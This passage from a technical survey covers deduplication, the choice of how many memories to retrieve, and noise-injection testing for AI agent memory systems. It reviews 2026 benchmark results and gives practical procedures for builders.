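A copy of a picked item adds little in the direction of the residual, so it scores low. After the first pick, the average contains only one item, whose weight must be 1. A candidate's score is then its similarity to the query minus its similarity to the first item, which is twice its maximal marginal relevance score at λ = 0.5. With the same embeddings, both methods choose the same second item, so MemPursuit would drop Ruth's new appointment too. The methods can differ from the third pick onwards.

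MemPursuit was tested on LoCoMo against an ordinary hybrid search, with the same 200 candidates per question. With ten items passed to the reader, MemPursuit raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. The share of questions for which the selection covered every session with evidence rose from 77.1 to 84.5 percent. Accuracy rose most on questions that combine several facts, from 63.1 to 75.9 percent. With 20 items, MemPursuit reached 85.1 percent accuracy, more than the hybrid search reached with 50. MemPursuit also raised accuracy in all four existing memory systems tested, by 2.5 to 9.3 points with ten items, although one of them got 4 points worse on questions about time.

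A good reranker improved accuracy more than MemPursuit did, even though it scores each item separately and has no rule against repetition. With 20 items, MemPursuit achieved about 73 percent of the accuracy gain of BGE-v2-m3, the best reranker in the comparison, and took about 3 percent as long. MemPursuit is therefore most useful where a reranker is too slow. The results don't show whether it would improve a list that a reranker has already sorted.

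### Separating facts before grouping them

Hu, Zhu and colleagues try to remove the overlap before the search begins. Their system, xMemory, first divides the history into segments that each cover one event. A model then extracts "components", such as a single fact, preference or change, from each segment, and each component keeps a link to its segment. Finally, the system puts related components into groups of up to 12 and splits or merges groups as new components arrive.

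Extracting facts before summarizing matters because similar conversations often differ in one detail. A summary of all Gina's messages about work could easily omit the month she lost her job. Extracting that fact first keeps it as a separate item.

At query time, xMemory picks groups and then components, favouring relevant ones whose neighbours it hasn't yet covered. It adds original text only if doing so reduces the answering model's uncertainty, measured from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word of its answer.

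Hu and colleagues measured coverage by counting how many retrieved blocks were needed to include every content word of the reference answer. On LoCoMo, xMemory needed 5.66 blocks on average and a plain vector search needed 10.81. Blocks from both methods were roughly 170 to 180 tokens long, so xMemory also needed about half the text. The measure only matches words, and words from the answer can also appear in passages that don't answer the question.

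With Qwen3-8B as the reader, xMemory's F1 was 43.98, compared with 40.88 for Nemori, the best of the other memory systems, and 36.48 for the plain search. The plain search gave the reader the 20 chunks whose vectors were most similar to the query's, without reranking them. This is a weak baseline, and a reranker might have closed much of xMemory's 7.5-point lead over it.

Switching parts of xMemory off shows where the gain comes from.

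| Version | F1 | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search of raw chunks | 36.48 | 8,633 |
| xMemory's store, ranked by similarity alone | 40.77 | 7,236 |
| The same, with selection for coverage | 40.64 | 6,321 |
| The same, with original text added only when useful | 42.55 | 6,557 |
| Full xMemory | 43.98 | 4,711 |

More than half of the improvement comes from the store. Selection for coverage, the step that most directly avoids repetition, did not raise F1 on its own. It added 1.4 points when the system also controlled how much original text the reader saw, and it reduced token use in both cases.

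The extraction step can also lose information. The model is prompted to skip anything that fails the test "Will this still be true in 6 months?", which would exclude Ruth's appointment on 21 May.

### What repetition does to the reader

Copies of a memory take up places in the top-k. Three studies from 2026 help show whether they also affect a reader that already has the evidence.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, used documents about invented events so that models could not answer from prior knowledge. For each of 1,900 questions, they gave the model one document that supports the answer, then up to five exact copies of it, five paraphrases of it, or five different documents that each support the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

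| Reader | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference, while different documents helped every model. Ross and colleagues credit the variety of genres, such as news reports and blog posts. Another explanation is that some documents are easier to use. Across the four models, a single encyclopedia article led to a correct answer 80 percent of the time, compared with only 53 percent for a single social media post. Adding documents makes it more likely that one states the fact clearly.

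Two conversations in which Ruth mentions her knee are more like two different documents than a document and its paraphrase. The second might explain what the first left vague, so removing it can lose information even if both support the same answer.

In the same study, replacing the single document with one paraphrase of it lowered accuracy for all four models, by 2 to 6 points, which is a reason to keep the original wording.

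Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, also found no clear effect on accuracy for questions that need two facts. They retrieved five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions and duplicated one passage, usually one the model had relied on. Qwen3 8B answered 58.5 percent correctly with and without the copy. GPT-5.2 went from 69 to 67 percent on 100 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The copy changed which passages the models reported using, and in one case a model gave the same correct answer but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

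Jain and Vedam added the copy as an extra passage, so it didn't displace anything. When they replaced the important passage with an unhelpful one, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 58.5 to 27.0 percent. A copy that is nearly harmless as an extra passage can therefore do serious harm if it displaces evidence.

Schelpe tested the opposite change, removing exact copies from the retrieved text. In the harder of two tests, each passage appeared about 3.5 times on average, and removing the copies cut 72 percent of the text. Five language models then judged whether the answers had changed in substance. They flagged 2 to 3.5 percent of the answers from each of four readers. With 200 questions per reader, that was too many to rule out a true rate above 5 percent, the study's limit. All four readers met the limit after a person reviewed the flagged answers and dismissed most of them. That review could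 only lower the count, because it didn't cover answers the judges had passed. The study used the author's own deduplication software, although any program that removes exact copies would produce the same text.

All three studies suggest that repeating evidence does little to improve accuracy when nothing contradicts it. But repetition can sway models when memories conflict, as in two earlier studies cited by Ross and colleagues. In one, paraphrases of a single document changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents. In the other, several copies from one source were as persuasive as agreement among several sources.

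These results are compatible, because repetition can't favor one claim over another when every passage agrees. They matter for agents because an old fact has had more time to be repeated than the fact that replaced it. If Ruth asked for a window seat six times before her operation and an aisle seat once afterwards, the reader may treat the six requests as stronger evidence. Tests can measure how strongly a particular reader does this by deliberately adding repeated history.

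### When to remove copies

An agent can remove copies when it writes a memory, in a periodic clean-up, or each time it searches.

Removing repeated memories as they are written keeps the store small from the start, but it carries the same risks as rewriting the history. In Bao and colleagues' test, for example, Mem0's updates and deletions slightly lowered its accuracy on LoCoMo.

A periodic clean-up can compare items that arrived months apart. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *MEMREFINE*, present a system that shrinks a finished store to a chosen size. It takes the two most similar items it has not yet judged and asks a model to choose one of three actions:

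- Delete one item if both carry the same facts, and keep the more specific one.
- Merge them if each has facts that the other lacks.
- Preserve both if their facts are clearly distinct.

MemRefine repeats this until the store is small enough or no pairs are left to judge. The baselines were keeping items at random and a fixed rule that deletes one of two items if their similarity is above a threshold and merges them otherwise. On LoCoMo, the full store of linked notes gave an F1 of 0.401.

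| Share of the store kept | MemRefine | Fixed similarity rule | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.401 | 0.402 | 0.309 |
| 50% | 0.390 | 0.399 | 0.285 |
| 30% | 0.363 | 0.348 | 0.237 |

Cutting the store by 30 percent did not hurt performance when the system chose carefully what to cut. The 30 percent included more than repeated memories, because the prompt also tells the model to delete greetings and small talk. The model's judgement beat the fixed rule only at the smallest store size, and the fixed rule was slightly better at half size. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little. Halving the store removed about 330 items per conversation and required at least 330 calls to the judging model, but these calls don't delay answers.

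MemRefine's prompt has no rule for corrections. It gives the judge the two texts and their similarity, but not when the agent saved them. Given Ruth's two appointments, the judge could delete the new date, or merge both into one item that doesn't say which is current. Kim and colleagues found no obvious damage of this kind, but their test was too small to rule it out. On ten LongMemEval questions about updated facts, the store of linked notes gave 6 correct answers before the clean-up and 5 or 6 afterwards.

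Removing copies at search time leaves the store intact, so if a bad rule spoils an answer, the builder can still change the rule. However, the removal has to run on every query, and the store keeps growing. The search also has to fetch more items than the agent needs. If it fetches ten and all are copies of the same memory, only one is left after removal. Fetching 50, removing the copies and then keeping the best ten avoids this.

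*MemX* (Sun, 2026) describes a memory for personal assistants that removes copies in two steps. It first collapses items with identical text. It then allows only one result for each combination of memory type and tags, so two procedures with the tags "ops" and "release" can't both appear. In a test with 37 questions about tagged records made from templates, this raised the number of questions with a correct item in the top three from 35 to 36 (94.6 to 97.3 percent).

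On 220,349 facts extracted from LongMemEval, the full system put a correct item in the top five for 51.6 percent of questions, compared with 56.6 percent for plain vector search. Sun attributes the loss to the tag rule. None of these facts has tags, so the rule would treat them all as one group and return a single result. This explanation is inconsistent with the paper's results, because the top-five score would then equal the top-one score, which was 29.8 percent. Sun also writes that items without tags are exempt from the rule. The full system added keyword search, a new ranking formula and a rejection step, any of which could have caused the loss.

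Removing repeated turns most clearly harmed RAW-RAG, which simply searches the raw history. When Bao and colleagues removed them, its score on MemoryAgentBench's test of learning from examples fell from 47.68 to 37.69 percent. In these tasks, the history is a long series of examples, many with labels, and the agent has to handle a new case in the same way.

Removing repeats could hurt here in three ways. Three identical messages with the label "refund" and one with the label "complaint" suggest that "refund" is the better guess, but keeping one of each turns the evidence into a tie. Two examples can also look like copies when they differ in the one word that decides the label. And if a turn contains many examples, a rule that keeps only one passage per turn discards examples that aren't copies. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. In all three cases, the removed text was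 useful because the task was to learn a pattern, while most deduplication rules are designed for finding a fact.

### What may safely be removed

The safest rules remove copies from what the reader sees and leave the store alone.

- If two searches return the same stored item, keep one. This is common when a system merges lexical and dense results, and removing the second loses nothing.
- Collapse word-for-word copies into one result, but record how many there were and when the agent saved each one. "No meat, as always" is a habit if it appears in ten conversations and perhaps a passing wish if it appears in one.
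- Treat paraphrases as copies only if neither contains a detail that the other lacks. Show the reader one of the originals instead of a newly written blend.
- Never treat two items as copies if they differ in a number, date, name or negation, or if one contains a phrase such as "from now on" or "just this once". Show both with their dates. A simple program can check for most of these differences before any similarity rule runs.
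- When two claims conflict, collapse the copies on each side before the reader sees them, so that the older claim doesn't win by repetition.
- Don't remove repeats from labelled examples or from records of past attempts. How often something happened is part of what they record.
- If the store has to shrink, begin with exact copies and greetings, and keep the deleted items in an archive for a while. MemRefine's results suggest that a careful cut of about 30 percent can be harmless, but that figure comes from LoCoMo and a store that keeps every turn.
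- Before switching any rule on, run the same test queries with and without it. Score questions about changed facts and tasks that learn from examples separately, because an average can hide a large loss on either.

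## Choosing how many memories the model reads

Removing copies frees places in the top-k, but the builder still has to choose k. A larger k retrieves more of the evidence but also more distractors. When Ruth asked for her usual flight, the top five items did not include Manchester. The top ten might include it, along with the contact form that gives Liverpool as her home airport.

Overall accuracy is the chance of finding the evidence times the chance of using it correctly, and raising k usually improves the former and harms the latter. With made-up but plausible figures:

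| k | Evidence retrieved | Correct, given the evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Raising k, the number of memories the model reads, helps as long as retrieval improves by a larger proportion than reading worsens. Raising k from 5 to 15 helps, because retrieval improves by 21 percent and reading worsens by 3 percent. Raising it from 15 to 60 does not, because retrieval improves by 8 percent and reading worsens by 10 percent.

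### How accuracy changes with k

Bao and colleagues varied how many of 128 candidate passages RAW-RAG passes to its reader, GPT-4o-mini, on MemoryAgentBench. Passing 5, 10, 30 or 60 passages instead of the default 15 changed the average score by no more than 1.3 points. Passing one passage lowered it by 11.73 points, and passing 120 lowered it by 14.57.

The exact value of k hardly matters over a wide range, so a builder can choose within that range by cost. At k = 120, the reranker discards only 8 of its 128 candidates, and the reader receives roughly 30,000 tokens or more. Most of the loss at this setting came from the tests on long texts and conflicting facts. Part of it may arise because a large selection is likely to include both the old and new versions of a fact. The reader, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably handle more passages.

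In the LoCoMo test by Zeng and colleagues, the best number of items to retrieve (k) depended on the form of the items. Scores with triples, atomic facts and summaries rose up to 100 items and fell at 200, while scores with passages rose moderately up to 50. A recommended k is therefore of little use without the item size. On HotpotQA, where the search had little text to leave out, passages scored about 77 at every k.

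When a model reranked 100 candidates, the best number to keep was smaller. Passages scored highest on HotpotQA when the reader got 10 of them, and scores fell when it got more than 50. The pattern was similar on LoCoMo.

Earlier work on document search found the same rise and fall. *LongRAG* (2024) reports that 200 short passages contained the answer for 91 percent of questions, but the model reading them gave worse answers because many of the other passages resembled the right one. According to *U-NIAH* (2025), GPT-4 kept improving up to 64 passages, while open models peaked and then declined.

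Better search does not remove the problem. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) combined one correct passage with growing numbers of wrong ones. Randomly chosen wrong passages did little harm, but those that a retriever had ranked highly did. Wrong passages from stronger retrievers were more harmful because they look like evidence.

### Errors made with the evidence in view

Language models were distracted by irrelevant text before agent memory existed. In 2023, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* showed that adding one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem could make the models of the time get it wrong.

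In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) test newer models on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 11 existing datasets and adds a distractor to each question. The distractor is a random document, a random conversation between someone else and a chatbot, or a "hard negative", which a model writes to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The researchers removed examples in which the added text was useful, leaving 2,766 per setting.

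The table gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on four of the datasets. MuSiQue and MultihopRAG contain questions that need several documents to answer, AIME 2025 is competition mathematics, and TauBench retail is customer service with tools.

| Dataset | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
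| AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TauBench retail | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |

The random chat is the closest match to an agent's memory because it is an old conversation about something else. It barely affected the document questions but nearly halved success on the customer-service tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost between 28 and 36 points. An agent that clearly marks retrieved chats as old might lose less.

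The drop of "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract is for one model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers averaged its scores with a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight, and the model scored 0.8 on one dataset. With an ordinary average, the drop is about 45 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest average drop is 38 percent with the harmonic mean and 29 percent with an ordinary average.

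Reader models also differ in which kinds of noise they tolerate. On MultihopRAG, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 51 points but gpt-oss-120b's by fewer than 5. DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points there to a random document and only 7 to a hard negative, although hard negatives usually do more harm.

Lee and colleagues built agents by giving the models a retriever and a calculator to call. These agents beat the plain models on clean questions but did worse than them with every kind of distractor. A misleading passage can shape an early step of an agent's plan, and later steps then build on that step.

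When the researchers grouped questions by how closely the distractor resembled them, closer resemblance went with lower accuracy and longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so distractor length doesn't explain the longer reasoning. The researchers conclude that extra reasoning in noisy settings often makes answers worse, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because a confusing question can cause both the long reasoning and the mistake.

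*SealQA*, a benchmark of questions with noisy search results, tested models at different levels of reasoning effort. More effort did not reliably improve the performance of GPT-5 or OpenAI's o-series models, and performance often levelled off or declined early. The position of a relevant document in the input mattered less than it did for older models, but the models still did not reliably identify relevant documents among many distractors.

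NoisyBench's seven models all date from 2025, so its figures probably overstate the problem for today's best models. The 2026 tests of agent memory include some newer models.

### Correct values that agents did not use

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, test whether agents act on what they remember. In their benchmark, MERIT, agents handle customer support, IT operations and personal errands over four to six sessions. A user might agree on a partial refund in one session, renegotiate the amount in another, and ask for the payment in a third without repeating the figure. The agent succeeds only if it pays the latest amount. Without memory, agents failed every task that depended on earlier sessions.

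With embedding search and GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the retrieved text contained the current value in 55 tasks about updated facts. The agent failed to use that value in 25 of them, or 45 percent. This rate is an upper bound because the automatic check sometimes missed that the agent had used the value. In a sample of 100 cases, a human annotator found seven such misses, usually because the format had changed, and no cases in which the check wrongly counted the value as used.

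The paper also uses "ignored" for several kinds of mistake. The search often returned the old amount beside the new one, without dates to show which was newer. Some agents chose the old amount, and others averaged the two or asked the user. These mistakes are partly a failure to present the memory properly.

Embedding search was also unpredictable on updated facts. Its success rate ranged from 30 to 95 percent across three models and three kinds of work. Three runs of the same setup in customer support gave 45, 90 and 75 percent, so one run is too few to judge the method. A summary that a model rewrote after each session scored 80 to 100 percent, and a fact store that overwrote old values scored 70 to 100 percent.

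Agents that read the entire raw history in order succeeded every time on the same tasks, so this result does not show that the history needs rewriting. The raw text contained what the agents needed, but the search removed the order that made it clear. RAW-RAG's passages include their timestamps, which may be one reason it performs better. A builder can get much of the same benefit by printing the date of every retrieved item and sorting the items from oldest to newest.

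Mishra and Mishra also tried combining the fact store with embedding search. In the GPT-4.1 mini pilot, this hybrid succeeded on updated facts 50 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 75 to 100 percent for the fact store alone, because the search retrieved values that the store had replaced. He and colleagues raised accuracy in their tests by combining raw and rewritten memories, but they reranked both kinds together.

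The researchers tested the effect of outdated records directly by adding them to the customer-support memories. At the higher of two rates, 30 percent, the hybrid's success fell by 25 points. This was the only drop that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fact store's success fell by 20 points when a model extracted the facts, but by no more than 5 with hand-written extraction rules, which rejected many of the bad records. Contradictory and irrelevant records made small differences that could be due to chance.

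Newer models were tested only on customer-support tasks with updated facts. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75 percent of the time with embedding search and every time with the full history, the summary or the fact store. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75 percent even with the full history. It quoted the right amounts but declined to pay them and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only record of the change was its own confirmation of what the customer had claimed. This caution would count as a memory failure in a test that scores completed refunds, but running the full history as a control distinguishes the two.

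### Personal memories in unrelated answers

The model can also use a memory that is true and current but irrelevant to the request. For example, Ruth might ask for a toast for a colleague's retirement and get one that mentions her knee operation. Many chat assistants make this more likely by adding a list of saved memories to every conversation, whatever the topic.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memories inappropriately influence a model's answers. It gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories about a user and a question from another area of life. Another model judged the answers, and a question counted as failed if any of three answers showed inappropriate influence. A separate set of 100 questions required the memories, to detect models that avoided this failure by ignoring memory altogether.

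| Model | Irrelevant memory leaked (%) | Useful memory missed or only partly used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91.0 | 12.0 |

The median leakage rate was 53 percent, but the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this rate does not estimate how often leaks happen in daily use. When they swapped the memories at random between questions, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. The ranking of the models is more informative than the rates. GPT-4o had low leakage but failed to use half of the useful memories, while Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both measures.

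Leaks were common when the question and a memory shared a phrase or a broad theme, which is also when a search would retrieve that memory. Models also applied the user's traits to other people in the question. For example, a model writing Ruth's birthday message to her sister could assume that her sister shares Ruth's traits.

Other 2026 benchmarks define the problem more broadly. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions on topics outside the user's stored preferences, where any personal reference is a mistake. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also covers agents that keep returning to the same preference and agents that mention something private in the wrong setting. A builder who tests only recall would miss all of these mistakes.

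### What the remedies cost

Reranking has the best evidence. Removing RAW-RAG's reranker lowered its average score on MemoryAgentBench by 3.92 points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.06 to 5.80). The accurate retrieval score fell most, from 67.85 to 59.13. Zeng and colleagues found that reranking passages with GPT-4o-mini improved results on all six of their datasets, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Reranking triples worsened results on four of the six, perhaps because three short phrases contain too little information for a reranker to use.

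RAW-RAG's searches took about 2.3 seconds per question on part of MEME, roughly twice as long as Mem0's. Using a large language model as the reranker takes longer, since it may have to score every candidate separately. *The Retriever Should Remember* (Feng, Ding and Fan, 2026) describes a system that saves scores so that it can make fewer scoring calls. For each of the first ten questions about a LoCoMo conversation, a model scores all 200 candidates. The system then gradually lowers the number to 35 and estimates the remaining scores from patterns in the earlier ones. For a conversation with 154 questions, the average in LoCoMo, it makes about a quarter of the usual scoring calls. Accuracy was 2.1 to 6.6 percent above embedding search, and the best versions came within 2.8 percent of full reranking. The method needs many questions about the same memories, so it offers little to a new user.

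A score threshold costs almost nothing and lets the search return no memories at all. A fixed k can't do this, because it returns k items even when none is relevant. *Learning When to Remember* (2026), which studies coding agents, derives when withholding a memory is the better choice. In simplified form, suppose a memory is useful with probability p, a useful memory brings a benefit b, and a useless one does harm h. The agent should pass it on only if

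p · b > (1 − p) · h, or equivalently p > h / (b + h)

p has to exceed 0.5 if a wrong memory does as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.75 if it does three times as much harm.

Estimating p is difficult, and embedding similarity is a poor substitute for p. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised a similarity threshold from 0 to 60 percent, average leakage fell from 50 percent to zero, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Useful memories often have little similarity to the question, such as a nut allergy when the user asks for a dessert. Letting a separate model choose the memories was a better compromise, though it adds a model call to every query. Leakage fell from 50 to 31 percent, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19 to 27 percent.

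An agent can instead learn when to return no memories. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) describes a gate for teams of agents. The gate decides separately whether to pass on each stored record, so it can pass on none, or more when a step needs them. It learns from whether the team completes its tasks, so training requires many tasks with a measurable result.

Any filter can also remove the context needed to understand a memory. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), which separates memories by subject, gives an example from a benchmark profile. One memory records that "she" began weekly therapy, and only earlier memories show that "she" is the user's girlfriend. Saving names instead of pronouns avoids this.

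Rosetta Memory (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an agent's memories to different models. One small language model tidies each memory when the agent saves it, and another rewrites the stored memories to suit the model that will read them. In one example, the system turned the same facts about two film directors into a table for a Gemini model and a chain of reasoning steps for a Claude model.

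The researchers tested the rewriting step with up to three irrelevant, outdated or conflicting entries added to the evidence. Compared with unfiltered memories, it raised F1 by 4 to 21 points, depending on the reader and the dataset. This is weak evidence that the step filters out noise, because there were only 34 questions per dataset, the store held only a few entries, and the averages include the case with no noise, where better presentation alone could explain a gain. The rewriting also sometimes removed a fact that the answer needed. It may suit a team that switches between readers, but for a builder with one reader, a reranker is a better first choice.

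Training the reader takes the most resources and requires access to its weights. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and gets a reward for each correct answer. Their addition, RARE, also rewards the model for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information before it answers. The scores below are their harmonic means with hard negatives.

| Model | Untrained | Reward for the answer only | With RARE |
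|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Most of the gain for the two smaller models came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the largest model gained less than three points in total. Training on worked examples lowered the score in eight of nine comparisons. A special prompt changed the two Qwen models' scores by only a few percent. A builder who can choose the reader model will probably gain more by switching to a better one than by training a weak one.

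### Setting k on held-out queries

RAW-RAG's default of 15 passages is a sensible starting point, and a test on the agent's own queries can show whether fewer would do.

1. Extend the set of marked queries used for choosing an item size to about 300. Add about 50 that need no memory, such as general questions and messages to other people. Set aside a third of each group for the final check.
2. Fix the reader, the reranker and a pool of 100 to 200 candidates. Run the queries with k at 1, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60. Give the reader the date of each item and sort the selected items from oldest to newest.
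3. For each k, record how often the reader received all the needed items, how often it then answered correctly, the overall accuracy and the number of tokens. Finding the answer's value alone is not enough. On MEME's questions about changed facts, RAW-RAG retrieved the value 91 percent of the time but the full chain of facts behind it only 56 percent of the time.
4. Compare two values of k on the same queries by counting those that only one of them gets right. If k = 15 alone is right on 14 queries and k = 5 alone on 6, the larger k leads by 8. The standard error of that lead is about √(14 + 6), or 4.5 queries, so the lead is less than two standard errors and could be chance. Choose the smallest k that is not clearly worse than the best.
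5. If the search is still finding more evidence at k = 60, try a second search before raising k further. Zeng and colleagues had a model rewrite the query using the first results and search again, which raised F1 for passages on LoCoMo from 40.6 to 45.1, more than reranking did. If the reader gets worse as k grows, keep k small and improve the reranker or the reader.
6. Try several thresholds on the reranker's score, and allow an empty result. Raise the threshold until the search starts to lose needed items, then check whether the queries that need no memory still get answers with personal details in them.
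7. Run the chosen settings once on the queries set aside in step 1. Repeat the whole test after changing the reader, because a distractor that one model ignores can mislead another.

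## Testing with growing amounts of irrelevant history

Settings that work for a memory store now may work less well as it grows. An agent that finds Ruth's aisle seat among 50 conversations may miss it among 500, even though the item is still there and unchanged. Noise injection can reveal this problem before users notice it. The tester keeps the question and its evidence fixed, adds conversations that don't help answer it, and measures what changes.

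### A procedure for adding noise

LongMemEval already places its evidence among unrelated chats, which Wu and colleagues simulated or took from the public collections ShareGPT and UltraChat. To measure the effect of a growing history, a tester has to run the same question against several memory stores that differ only in how much irrelevant history they hold.

1. Choose questions that need the memory. Ask each one with no memory at all, and set aside those the model still gets right. For Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, a benchmark about websites an agent has used, the best model answered only 14.1 percent of the questions this way.
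2. Run each question with its evidence alone. This shows which errors have nothing to do with noise. In LongMemEval-V2, GPT-5.4-mini answered 65 percent of questions from the complete task records that held the answers, and 86 percent from the relevant excerpts plus short notes.
3. Collect sessions to add, matching the evidence in length, style and dates. *VoxMem* (2026) trims its filler so that length doesn't reveal which sessions matter, and limits how often one session can reappear. It also separates ordinary filler from sessions chosen to resemble the evidence. Results for the two kinds belong in separate columns, because look-alikes usually do more harm.
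4. Check that no added session contains the answer. Search for the answer and its paraphrases, then read the matches. Benchmark labels are not enough, since annotators may have marked only the session they wrote the question from. As a further check, run the added sessions without the evidence. The score should be no higher than with no memory.
5. Add the sessions in steps, such as 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, with each store containing all of the previous one. Keep the evidence at the same date and position. *Keep It InMind* uses one 47-session background for every task and inserts the memory at the same point, so that only the memory differs. Repeat the test with a second random selection of sessions.
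6. Rebuild the store from the beginning at each size, and check that the evidence is still in it. A system that merges or deletes items can lose the evidence while processing the noise, even though the original history still contains it.
7. Hold the budgets equal. Every system needs the same reader, the same number of searches and the same limit on retrieved tokens, rather than the same k.
8. Log every memory call, with the query, the items returned, the tokens and the time.
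9. Run raw-history retrieval with a reranker on the same stores. If it holds up equally well, the memory system's extra machinery isn't what protects it.

For Ruth's flight, step 4 would exclude a session where she complains about parking at Manchester airport, because the agent could also learn her airport from that session. It would also exclude a session where she asks for a window seat again, because that request changes the right answer.

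A tester can also add noise after the search. *FocusMem* (2026), which presents a memory for agents that operate websites, replaces some or all of the top three retrieved task records with irrelevant ones. This tests how the agent handles bad results, but not whether the search produces them. When all three are replaced, no useful record remains, so the right comparison is an agent given no retrieved task records.

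### Results with up to 400 added sessions

Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied much of this procedure to six memory systems in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*. They began with only the evidence for each question, which averaged about 1.2 sessions and 4,200 tokens, and added 100, 200, 300 and then 400 other sessions. The largest histories had about 1.03 million tokens. The agents were Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters.

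An agent could search its memory repeatedly before answering, and the researchers counted its calls. They then scored each finished run against a budget of B calls:

Pass@B = P(correct answer, at most B calls)

p_wrong = P(wrong answer, at most B calls)

p_exh = P(more than B calls, whatever the answer)

Every run belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the three shares add up to 1 and

Pass@B = 1 − p_wrong − p_exh

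The 90th-percentile number of calls is the smallest number that at least 90 percent of runs do not exceed, so it shows how much searching the hard questions cause. The breakdown point is the first tested number of added sessions at which Pass@B is below a chosen target, here 70 percent.

The table gives percentages for three of the systems on LongMemEval with a budget of two calls. HippoRAG stores passages, facts and names in a graph and answers each question with one search. LiCoMemory also uses a graph, but the agent can search it several times. Mem0 also allows repeated searches. Mem0's Pass@2 figures in the table were calculated from the two failure shares.

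| Memory and agent | Pass@2, evidence only | Pass@2, 400 added | Wrong within budget, 400 added | Over budget, 400 added | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG, 8B | 78.2 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 100 |
| HippoRAG, 32B | 82.6 | 63.5 | 36.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| HippoRAG, 235B | 84.8 | 68.8 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 300 |
| LiCoMemory, 8B | 53.5 | 52.2 | 9.2 | 38.6 | 0 |
| LiCoMemory, 32B | 78.6 | 78.5 | 5.8 | 15.7 | above 400 |
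| LiCoMemory, 235B | 81.4 | 80.1 | 17.9 | 2.0 | above 400 |
| Mem0, 8B | 43.6 | 13.0 | 85.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Mem0, 32B | 37.6 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 83.6 | 0 |
| Mem0, 235B | 23.2 | 16.8 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 0 |

HippoRAG never makes a second call, so all of the 16 to 20 points it lost were due to wrong answers. With the 32B model, its score fell from 82.6 percent to below 70 with the first 100 sessions, which accounts for at least 12.6 of the 19.1 points it lost. A breakdown point of 100 therefore means that the breakdown occurred somewhere between 1 and 100 sessions. Smaller first steps would have located it more precisely.

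LiCoMemory's scores barely changed as irrelevant history was added. They stayed near 80 percent with the two larger models and fell from 53.5 to 52.2 percent with the smallest. The smallest model went over budget in 37.2 percent of runs even when the store held only the evidence, so noise wasn't its main problem. Larger models were better at stopping. With 400 added sessions, the 90th-percentile number of calls was 5 for the smallest model, 4 for the middle one and 2 for the largest.

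LiCoMemory also reranks its results by time and meaning, which may explain part of its stability, but the study doesn't test the reranker separately. It also doesn't include raw-history retrieval with a reranker. The closest system to that is OpenClaw, which searches blocks of text once. With the largest model, OpenClaw's Pass@2 fell from 74.0 to 69.5 percent, a smaller loss than HippoRAG's, but it was tested on only 200 queries, compared with 500 for Mem0 and 2,000 for HippoRAG and LiCoMemory.

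LongMemEval has only 500 questions, and the paper doesn't explain how it got 2,000 queries from them. If the extra queries are variants of the same questions, the confidence intervals of about two points are too narrow, and four points would be more realistic. HippoRAG's losses would still be clear. Its breakdown at 300 with the largest model is doubtful even with two-point intervals, because the final score of 68.8 percent is within two points of the target.

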